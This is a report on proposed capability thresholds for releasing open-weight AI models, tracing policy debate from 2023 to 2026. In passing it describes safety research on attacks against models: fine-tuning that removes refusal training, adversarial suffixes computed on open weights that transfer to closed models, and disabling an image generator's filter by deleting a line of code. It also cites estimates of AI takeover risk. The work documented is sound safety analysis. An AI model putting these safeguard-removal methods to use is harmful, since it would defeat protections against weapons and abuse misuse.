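# Capability thresholds for releasing open-weight AI models

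## The first proposals for a limit, 2023 to early 2024

A capability threshold for open-weight AI models is a stated level of ability at which the rules for releasing a model change. A developer may publish a model below the threshold for anyone to download, run and modify, but must keep a model above it on its own servers, share it only with selected people, or meet extra conditions before publishing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed an early version to the US Senate in July 2023. Researchers led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an institute in Oxford, published another that September, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, followed with a third in March 2024.

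### Why published weights are different

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Producing them through training costs far more than using them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the GovAI paper, puts the cost of training Meta's Llama-2-70B at $1.7 million to $3.4 million, and of running a downloaded copy at about $4 an hour in rented chips.

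Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. A law firm might use it to teach a model the style of its contracts. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests, and it can add abilities that the developer removed or never put in. Adding abilities is harder because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and some skill. Filters outside the model are even easier to disable than refusal training. Deleting one line of code switched off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

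When a company hosts a model, users send requests to its servers, usually through an API (an interface for other programs), and never hold the weights. The company can see the requests, block accounts, and change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because deleting the official copy would have left every other copy working.

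Publishing a corrected version does not help much either. People install ordinary software patches because they benefit from them, but a safety patch for a model usually removes a function, and anyone who wants that dangerous function keeps the old file.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard evidence on AI regulation from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The senators were already thinking about open weights. Meta had restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights had leaked about a week later. Earlier in July, Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

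*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) listed a dozen regulatory measures. One would limit access to the source code and trained versions of advanced models "beyond a critical threshold of competency" to people and organisations with a licence. Bengio recognised that licensing could hand the technology to a few large companies, and added that a substantial fraction of the licence holders should have a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-good objectives.

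Bengio did not say where the threshold lies. He also proposed making developers register any model trained with more than a specified amount of computing power, but did not give the amount. "Competency" refers to general ability rather than any particular harm. That fits the rest of his testimony, in which he worried about people losing control of systems more capable than themselves as well as about bad actors using AI. But it makes the threshold broad, since a model could cross it while knowing very little virology.

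At the hearing, Bengio was blunter at first and more careful later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official transcript, records him warning that anyone could take a published model and tune it into an internet troll for a tiny fraction of the hundred million dollars it cost to train. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, asked for fixes, Bengio suggested releasing no more large pretrained models, which would have halted releases based on size without any test of danger. He thought governments could bring this about because so few companies were able to build such models.

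When Blumenthal returned to open source near the end, Bengio narrowed his claim, saying that dangerous releases were a "tiny minority" of open code. But he thought the seven companies that had just made safety commitments at the White House probably each defined a dangerous system differently. He wanted government to supply a definition, "which is going to keep moving", and ensure that future releases are carefully evaluated first. A moving definition makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. The government could later relax it and let developers publish models they had held back, but tightening it would not recall models whose weights were already published.

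Amodei doubted that anyone considered small and medium models seriously dangerous, and he was not sure he objected even to the open models released up to then. He was concerned about the frontier models, the most capable of their time, that he expected in two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It found that existing systems could fill in some of the steps that textbooks and Google leave out, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that later systems would fill in all of them.

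That forecast has held up in part. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models could give such help, but the timing is close to what Amodei told the senators.

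He also tried to shift the burden of proof to the advocates of open release. A company that publishes its model's weights loses the ability to monitor use, alter the model or cut off a user. He said there might be ways to publish a model so that its guardrails are harder to get around, but this was "a much harder problem", and the advocates should be challenged to solve it. No such advocate was on the panel. Russell agreed with the other two witnesses and added that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would not escape liability by printing advice on the packet.

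### The GovAI paper of September 2023

Seger and colleagues, a group of more than twenty authors from GovAI, universities and other institutes, wrote the first long treatment of the idea. They use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights anyone can download free of charge, which this report calls "open-weight".

Their subject is the "highly capable" model, which they define as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They avoided the word "frontier" on purpose. The frontier moves on, and a dangerous model that has fallen behind it is still dangerous. (Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, was looser in conversation: she told the podcaster Daniel Filan that when talking about open release she was mainly interested in frontier models.)

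Because high ability alone is not a reason to hold a model back, the argument also needs the claim that such models may develop dangerous capabilities, able to cause "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions". Examples include helping non-experts obtain biological weapons and giving attackers unprecedented means of breaking into computers. The evidence for this in 2023 was early. One tester had used GPT-4 to find the formula of a novel molecule and order the substance to their home, and Anthropic had described the help its models could give to a would-be bioweapon maker as "likely small today".

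The paper is not quite consistent about the risk from the next generation of models. A footnote states that the paper does not claim existing models are too risky and makes no prediction about the next generation, but the main text calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. The two passages are compatible if the assumption is a basis for planning and not a forecast, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a rather different idea of the paper.

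Seger and colleagues accept the usual view that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can find many bugs anyway, a patch usually fixes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to everyone. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, they expect openness to favour attackers when it comes to capable AI models, for four reasons.

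- **Unsupervised changes.** Attackers can strip out safeguards and fine-tune new abilities in. The owner of an API can inspect a customer's fine-tuning data, whereas nobody inspects what happens on a private machine.
- **Knowledge of weak points.** Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.
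- **Slow and partial repairs.** Developers often cannot tell where in a model a fault comes from, and some faults, such as bias learned from the training data, may be impossible to remove entirely.
- **Repairs that do not spread.** Downstream developers often fail to install updates even for ordinary software, and with models they may have a motive not to.

If people can download a model, it follows almost directly that they can change it without supervision and that later fixes may not reach their copies. The argument that open weights expose weak points is less one-sided than it looks, because researchers used open weights to find the attack and then made it public. Seger and colleagues call their overall conclusion tentative, and expect the balance of risks and benefits to vary with the model, its use and the components released.

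They also consider whether attackers could use the models they download. Few people have the skill and hardware to modify a large model, but tutorials are multiplying and computing is getting cheaper. Some attacks also need very little skill or hardware, since someone looking for a way into a power grid, for example, may need to find only one flaw.

### Substitutes for open release

Withholding a model's weights means losing some benefits of open release, and the paper has more pages on replacing those benefits than on the dangers. Its main substitute is structured access, which lets others use or study a model through a controlled channel without giving them the weights. Ordinary API access is the simplest kind. A research API would let vetted outsiders fine-tune and probe a model more freely than customers can.

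For work that requires the weights themselves, Seger and colleagues suggest gated download, in which the developer gives the file to named recipients after checking who they are and, where feasible, puts a unique fingerprint in each copy. They acknowledge the risk of leaks, which was large. Meta had approved recipients of LLaMA case by case, but the weights had recently leaked anyway.

Staged release widens access in steps, with checks between them. In the paper's version, a developer puts successively larger versions of a model behind an API and watches what people do with each. If the developer has to add many safety measures between stages, that is good evidence against publishing the weights, since anyone could then remove those measures. Staged release takes longer, and a rival that skips the stages can take customers in the meantime, so the practice may not last unless regulation requires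 it across the whole industry.

Seger and colleagues add outside audits, and bounties for members of the public who report safety failures. An early OpenAI trial of such a bounty drew over 1,500 submissions, but by the company's account, few revealed anything its own testers had missed. Audits can be less reliable when developers choose their own auditors, because they can pick friendly ones.

These substitutes seem decent for finding flaws from outside, though testers with less access will miss some. The 2023 paper concedes that open release helps most with building new applications. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires full or nearly full access. The paper played this down because interpretability methods could not yet handle the largest models. That argument has since weakened. Casper and colleagues point to independent safety research on a near-frontier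 model that became possible because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly.

Another argument for open release is that it takes power away from a handful of companies. Seger and colleagues break this argument down by asking who gets to develop AI, use it, profit from it and govern it. Open release does most for development and least for governance, because it gives the general public hardly any say over decisions about AI, including the decision to publish a model, which a company normally makes alone. Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies and democratically selected oversight boards, which could vote to keep a model closed.

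Their five recommendations run as follows:

1. Both developers and governments should accept that publishing certain highly capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first.
2. Developers should decide on the basis of a rigorous risk assessment that covers what others could make of the model by fine-tuning. Testers therefore need fine-tuning access before release.
3. Developers should work out what they want from open release and look for less risky ways of getting it.
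4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should jointly set detailed standards for which components of a model to release, and in which combinations.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, through liability, licensing or fines.

The paper notes that courts cannot apply liability rules before a release, so only regulation can enforce compliance in advance. It also warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, and it declines to recommend a particular mix of policies.

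The paper sets no numerical threshold for models. Its only comparable figures come from earlier work and describe the scale of harm: tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The restriction is not meant to be permanent. According to the abstract, such models should not be published, "at least not initially", and the paper predicts that some will become safe to release as society's defences and safety techniques improve.

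### Anthropic's post of March 2024

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) mainly argues for having outsiders test powerful models and discusses open release only briefly. Anthropic first conceded that the vast majority of AI systems, "perhaps even all of them", were safe to publish, and it expected them to remain so. Its doubt was about future frontier models, and even for those it said that whether they could do serious harm was unresolved.

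If a developer finds its model capable of a serious misuse, it can still host the model and run classifiers, which are programs that detect and block attempts at the misuse. It can also limit fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has checked and who have signed a contract not to tune the model towards that misuse. Neither safeguard is available if the developer publishes the model. Anthropic would instead require the developer to train the model to resist the misuse and find a way to make it withstand fine-tuning on data that would bring the misuse back.

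Developers could already do the first, more or less, by training models on human or AI feedback. Nobody could reliably do the second, and nobody can yet. Casper and colleagues write that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protections can only make them harder to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable "unlearning" of dangerous capabilities as a problem for researchers to solve. Read strictly, then, Anthropic's condition amounts to a ban on publishing any model capable of a listed misuse. A looser reading would require only that tampering be expensive, but someone would then have to specify how expensive, and the post gives no figure.

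Anthropic also wrote that it "is not an impartial actor here", since it mainly develops proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to decide what is acceptable in open models. It wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and to apply the same tests to hosted and published models. It also acknowledged that a rich company could exploit ideas like its own about open models to capture its regulators. This candour is welcome but limited, because Anthropic left the list of misuses to others while writing the conditions for publication itself, and the harder condition applies only to developers that release weights. The company returned to the question in July 2026.

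### How the three proposals differ

| | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | General competence past a critical threshold | Government, through licences and a definition it keeps revising | Only licence holders have access, and many of them must spread the benefits |
| Seger and colleagues | A risk assessment in which the dangers outweigh the benefits of openness | The developer, under shared standards, with government oversight where stakes are high | Structured access or staged release, with open release possible later |
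| Anthropic | Capability for a misuse on a short agreed list | Third parties that define the misuses and run the tests | Publication only if the model resists both the misuse and fine-tuning towards it |

These rules would lead to different decisions about some models. If a developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data for a very capable general model, Bengio's written rule could still restrict the model for its competence alone, while Anthropic's would allow its release if it failed at every listed misuse and nobody could fine-tune it to succeed. If a model gave some help to attackers but much more to hospitals and security teams, Seger and colleagues could approve its release after weighing the harms and benefits, but Anthropic's conditions don't allow benefits to offset a serious misuse.

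The proposals also differ on how the limit could change over time. Under Bengio's definition, it could rise or fall. Seger and colleagues expect it to rise as defences improve. For Anthropic, if a technical advance made a model truly resistant to fine-tuning, that model would be fit to publish however capable it was.

None of the three proposals included a test that a developer could run on a finished model to learn whether it exceeded the limit. They also didn't specify whether a regulator should judge a model by everything it enables or only by its marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow.

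## The case against a limit, 2023 to 2024

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, published one of the longest arguments against limits two weeks before Bengio testified. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) answered *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for openness before the Senate that September, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, did so at two international meetings in November. LeCun and Ng also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* of October 2023, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures.

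The Mozilla signatories conceded that open models carry risks and held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". They rejected the claim that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. Bengio, GovAI and Anthropic had not made that claim, so the two sides were partly disputing different things. But the advocates also made four claims that count against any limit.

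### Openness and safety research

According to the Mozilla statement, "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Howard drew on computer security, where experts distrust "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. He wanted leading specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons to study full models and share their results.

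*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave more detail. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It argued that several kinds of safety research need the weights. Companies also regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safeguards can block legitimate work too, and one team that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, had to use a model without filters.

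Structured access addresses part of this, mainly for outsiders who test models for flaws. A company could also agree to keep old versions running on the research API that Seger and colleagues proposed, but the company would be choosing who examines its models. Kapoor and colleagues, however, accept that some research needs more than the weights. Tracing the origin of a model's biases, for example, requires the training data, which developers of open models do not usually publish.

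### Openness and power

Howard's main argument is that requiring AI models to be safe would concentrate power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so a regulator that insists on safe models must deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service like ChatGPT. The developer's staff would keep the full version, which can do far more. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants to compete will need that version. Large companies and governments could train their own, for about $100 million by Howard's 2023 estimate, and unscrupulous people could get a copy through theft or bribery, but everyone else would have only the service.

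He also considered what would happen if AI progress stalls, and thought regulation would then be unnecessary but bearable. So his argument applies fully only if AI becomes very powerful, which is also when supporters of a limit most want one.

Howard's belief that nobody can stop weights from spreading is in tension with his belief that restrictions would confine them to a few. His list of eventual "haves" includes organised crime, the friends and family of insiders, and anyone who visits the right darknet site. If leaks are that common, power is not very concentrated, and if they are rare, the limit is working. The worrying case is in between, where criminals get the weights and hospitals don't, but better security would help there too.

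Open weights also spread some kinds of power better than others. Anyone who holds them can change what a model will and won't do. The developer of a closed model keeps most of that control, since hosted fine-tuning shares only a little of it and the host can withdraw it. But running a large model takes expensive chips, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration among chip suppliers. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that people often use "open" more as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description.

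Giving more people power means giving some of it to attackers. Howard replied that most people are not "Bad Guys" and that this majority, with full access to AI, would find and counter the threats. This would work only if defenders kept pace with attackers, which Seger and colleagues doubted.

### Competition and science

LeCun argued to senators that people should be able to share ideas, papers, open-source code and trained models quickly and freely, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. The commercial case is that a hospital or bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending records to anyone. A small company can also build on Llama 2 without paying the roughly $6 million that Kapoor and colleagues estimate it would have cost to train the series at early 2024 prices.

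A threshold would take away only the models above it, so users of open models would lose the difference between the best model that developers may publish and the best model there is. That loss would have been small in 2024, when few people thought any published model exceeded the threshold, but it grows as models improve. Structured access would serve a hospital poorly, because the hospital would have to trust the host with its records. Kapoor and colleagues add that the economic benefits of openness are still largely undocumented, and that open developers lack the user feedback that hosting companies use to improve their models.

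*Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) opposed both outlawing open source and passing regulations that stifle it. Stifling regulation is the more realistic danger. For example, a law that holds developers responsible for every later use of a model is nearly impossible to obey once other people have the weights.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Howard thought licensing invited it, because newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the leaders'. In his view, the board that granted permission might become the most powerful group in the world. He also pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

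The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few* describes a post in which LeCun warned Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, that regulation could leave a few companies in control of AI. According to a copy of the post in a forum thread, *Regulate Us!*, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

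An interest in a conclusion does not make it false. Anthropic had admitted its own interest, while Bengio and Russell were academics with no closed model to sell. Opponents of a limit had interests too. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, introduced himself as Meta's chief AI scientist, two months after Meta released Llama 2, and three people from Mistral, a French company that publishes weights, signed the Mozilla statement. The charge is a serious objection to Bengio's licences but a weaker one to a short list of misuses that independent testers check, although even then the testing costs would fall hardest on small developers.

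Howard, LeCun and Ng all preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the development of models. Howard reasoned that a model is a mathematical function and can do no harm until somebody uses it. He proposed holding people liable for harmful uses, requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hardening equipment such as benchtop DNA printers. Liability should deter a hospital or a bank, but it will not deter a terrorist, who already faces far worse penalties. Hardening equipment could stop a terrorist, and if it works well enough, a published model may add very little danger.

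### Measuring what a release adds

That is the question behind marginal risk, and the answer depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier Stanford brief in which the baseline could be either closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps and applied them to published studies, including one by Gopal and colleagues (2023) on whether language models could give people access to pandemic viruses. For that study, the steps are as follows.

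1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Gopal and colleagues did this clearly: people without training use a model to obtain and make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Here that means asking how far a lone attacker could get with search engines and published papers. The study had no such analysis.
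3. Describe the existing defences. Gopal and colleagues discussed how many researchers can assemble an influenza virus, and people's immunity to past pathogens. They left out controls on raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesisers.
4. Show what open models add to the risk in step 2, given the defences in step 3. Gopal and colleagues compared their model neither with the internet nor with closed models whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Two other studies, both from early 2024, did make the internet comparison and found no significant increase in access to the information an attacker needs.
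5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Gopal and colleagues suggested legal liability and insurance, without evidence that either would work. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how well controls on buying materials would hold up, since information may not be the main obstacle.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The big one is whether somebody could fine-tune a model to help cause a *novel* pandemic, which would raise the marginal risk. How much the internet already gives away pulls the estimate down. The study examined neither.

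Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies, one for each type of misuse, and judged six incomplete, all except a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Four of the six, including the one on biological misuse, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The cybersecurity study was the GovAI paper, which named no particular attackers and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to malware attacks. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. The seven studies were also hand-picked and are only part of the literature.

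The framework can also support the case against openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it themselves, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models can run on a phone or laptop, and anyone can fine-tune them to depict a particular person.

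It has gaps as a guide to release decisions, and Kapoor and colleagues list some of them. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. If the baseline is always the last model released, a series of small increases in risk can also add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

The most important reply is that a finding that the models of early 2024 added little to a search engine is good evidence about those models but poor evidence about their successors. Gopal and colleagues had asked about *future* language models, and Amodei had warned the Senate about systems two or three years away. Advocates of open release could point to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 for fear of disinformation, without finding misuse during that time. But one false alarm about a weak model can't show that later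 alarms are false. Tests in 2025 and 2026 have since changed the evidence on biological and cyber risks.

### The American government's answer in July 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on open weights, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. NTIA adopted the marginal risk standard and made it stricter by requiring an open model's risk to exceed that of closed models, other technologies, and open models already in circulation. It added that the existence of one unsafe model does not justify distributing another.

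NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It stated that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than the internet did. It found the added cyber risk unclear.

The NTIA's 2024 report advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for now. A ban would cut off the research that could show whether a ban is needed. It could also drive investment and talent to more permissive countries, and the risks would remain if developers there kept publishing models. An NTIA fact sheet (2024) presented the recommendations as "in support of" making powerful models widely available, which is somewhat more favorable than the report's own conclusion.

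NTIA admitted that monitoring might reveal evidence of danger only after a dangerous model had been released. It proposed watching closed models, because their abilities tend to appear in open models within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Although its advice was to wait for evidence, NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

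For each risk, NTIA wanted officials to choose indicators and set thresholds for them in advance. Once an indicator crossed its threshold, the government should consider acting, and it could restrict weights if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. A sample grid for weapons combines two indicators: how much education someone needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. Under the grid, if a person with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If building it took a doctorate and the materials were lightly regulated, the government should do nothing. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but it is a capability threshold that depends partly on defences outside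 the model, such as controls on materials.

### Where the two sides had come to agree

The same month, people who had been on different sides published a joint paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had invited experts to Bellagio, Italy, that April. The paper's 18 authors include Elizabeth Seger, staff of Anthropic, Meta and Hugging Face, and two signatories of the Mozilla statement.

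They agreed that open models are a lasting and mostly beneficial part of AI, and that they had no compelling evidence that any major company had released one "which, in retrospect, it clearly shouldn't have". They called that judgement tentative because methods for assessing a model's overall impact were immature. They also agreed that some models, especially future ones, could be risky enough to need "precautionary friction", meaning staged release or structured access before any publication of the weights, and that frontier models should in many cases go through it. They held that release decisions should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, which the six steps do not do.

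Advocates of openness conceded that a developer should sometimes hold weights back, and advocates of limits conceded that the releases so far had been defensible. These advocates spoke only for themselves, however, and did not include Howard, LeCun, Ng or Bengio.

Bateman and colleagues list 17 open questions, including who should make release decisions and what form a risk threshold should take. They also describe a disagreement in the field about better testing. Some people hope it will show how close a model is to a defined danger zone, while others expect the zone's location to remain disputed however good the tests become.

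## Measuring where the limit lies, 2025 and 2026

### Counting computation

The amount of computation used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure about it. The developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and the weeks they ran. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses this figure as a proxy for capability, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce any it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as systemic risks.

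The threshold matters more to open developers than to closed ones. A company that publishes weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from much of the documentation the Act requires, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It loses that exemption if its model is above the threshold. The Act does not forbid publication at any level, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model as they would a hosted one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how the EU's voluntary code of practice addresses this by steering open developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

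Better algorithms make training compute a weaker proxy for capability. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the line of 10^25. DeepSeek's V3, published that December, activates only 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is a third of the line and less than a tenth of Meta's total, yet V3 beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Regulators could lower the line every year to keep up, but it would then cover many harmless models as well.

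Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, weakens it further. The new model gains much of what the other model learned without repeating its training. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that this lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. American developers also use distillation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained its open model, Inkling, partly on data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

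Training compute still seems a reasonable basis for choosing which models to test first, but it is a poor guide to which ones are safe to release.

### Anthropic's line and Claude Opus 4

Testing for the dangerous ability itself is harder. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the protections that go with this threshold, although it had not determined that the model had reached it.

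Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on stand-in tasks related to weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4. The experts Anthropic consulted described making one as a long process that demands knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often has one or more bottlenecks. Testers can measure how well a model helps with parts of that process, but a high score on the parts does not show whether a real person would complete the whole.

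Anthropic's policy requires the stricter protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below, but it was not clear that Opus 4 was. In practice, the limit is therefore the point where testers can no longer rule the danger out, which comes before the point where they could prove it. The gap between the two points depends on how good the tests are.

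This kind of caution has few drawbacks for a hosted model. Anthropic added classifiers that use some extra computing and wrongly block some legitimate questions, but it could remove them if further testing cleared the model. An open developer has no such halfway measure and must either publish the weights or wait. Waiting whenever danger can't be ruled out will keep some harmless models private, while publishing unless danger is proven may let people download a dangerous model before the proof is available. How much evidence of danger a developer requires before withholding the weights probably matters more than how it words the threshold.

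### Greenblatt's argument against opposing release

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed the Opus 4 decision and asked whether people worried about catastrophic AI risk should oppose the open release of models above this threshold. He concluded that they should not, even though he expected such releases to kill a great many people.

Greenblatt estimated that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where models this capable exist only behind good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. By his figures, COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths, so the higher total would require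 a bigger increase or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain. It depends on how many moderately competent would-be bioterrorists there are and whether an early attack would inspire imitators.

He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that publishing a model instead of only hosting it would bring ordinary benefits that large. On these effects alone, he thought release would do more harm than good.

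The risk of people later losing control of much more powerful AI changed Greenblatt's answer. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models help researchers outside the big companies study how models work and how to make them safe, and they show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these effects would probably save more lives than bioterrorism would take.

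Greenblatt's argument is powerful but fragile because the numbers are so large. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so reducing that figure by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of bioterrorism deaths on his estimate, and an equal increase would double the toll. He accepted that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he considered probably bad. Nobody can measure effects that small, so even whether the net effect is good or bad is a matter of judgement.

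Greenblatt agreed that structured access would substantially weaken his case. If companies gave outside safety researchers deep access to hosted models, much of the benefit would be available without the deaths. Someone who expects governments and companies to handle later risks competently also has little reason to accept those deaths. He was less persuaded by the argument that opposing releases early would set a precedent for stopping more dangerous ones. That would mean a hard political fight for an uncertain gain, over a demand that its own supporters might not believe in.

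He would not campaign for such releases, however, and would regard one as a unilateral and aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate third party had decided on it. He wanted companies to keep their safety promises, filter dangerous virology out of training data and press for better screening of DNA orders. He also set a higher limit of his own. He thought open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help.

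### Two developers test their own models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after studying how a skilled attacker might modify it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a new open model refuses harmful requests, since attackers can alter the model after release. They produced versions that no longer refused, and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

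They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its own "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, which is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's CBRN-3.

On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often by a small margin. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. Wallace and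 colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The design is much better than a refusal test, but the comparison was uneven. OpenAI trained its own model for harmful tasks but did not do the same for rival models, so the study underestimates what an attacker could get from them and probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The margin below the limit was also smaller than the comparison with o3 suggests, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

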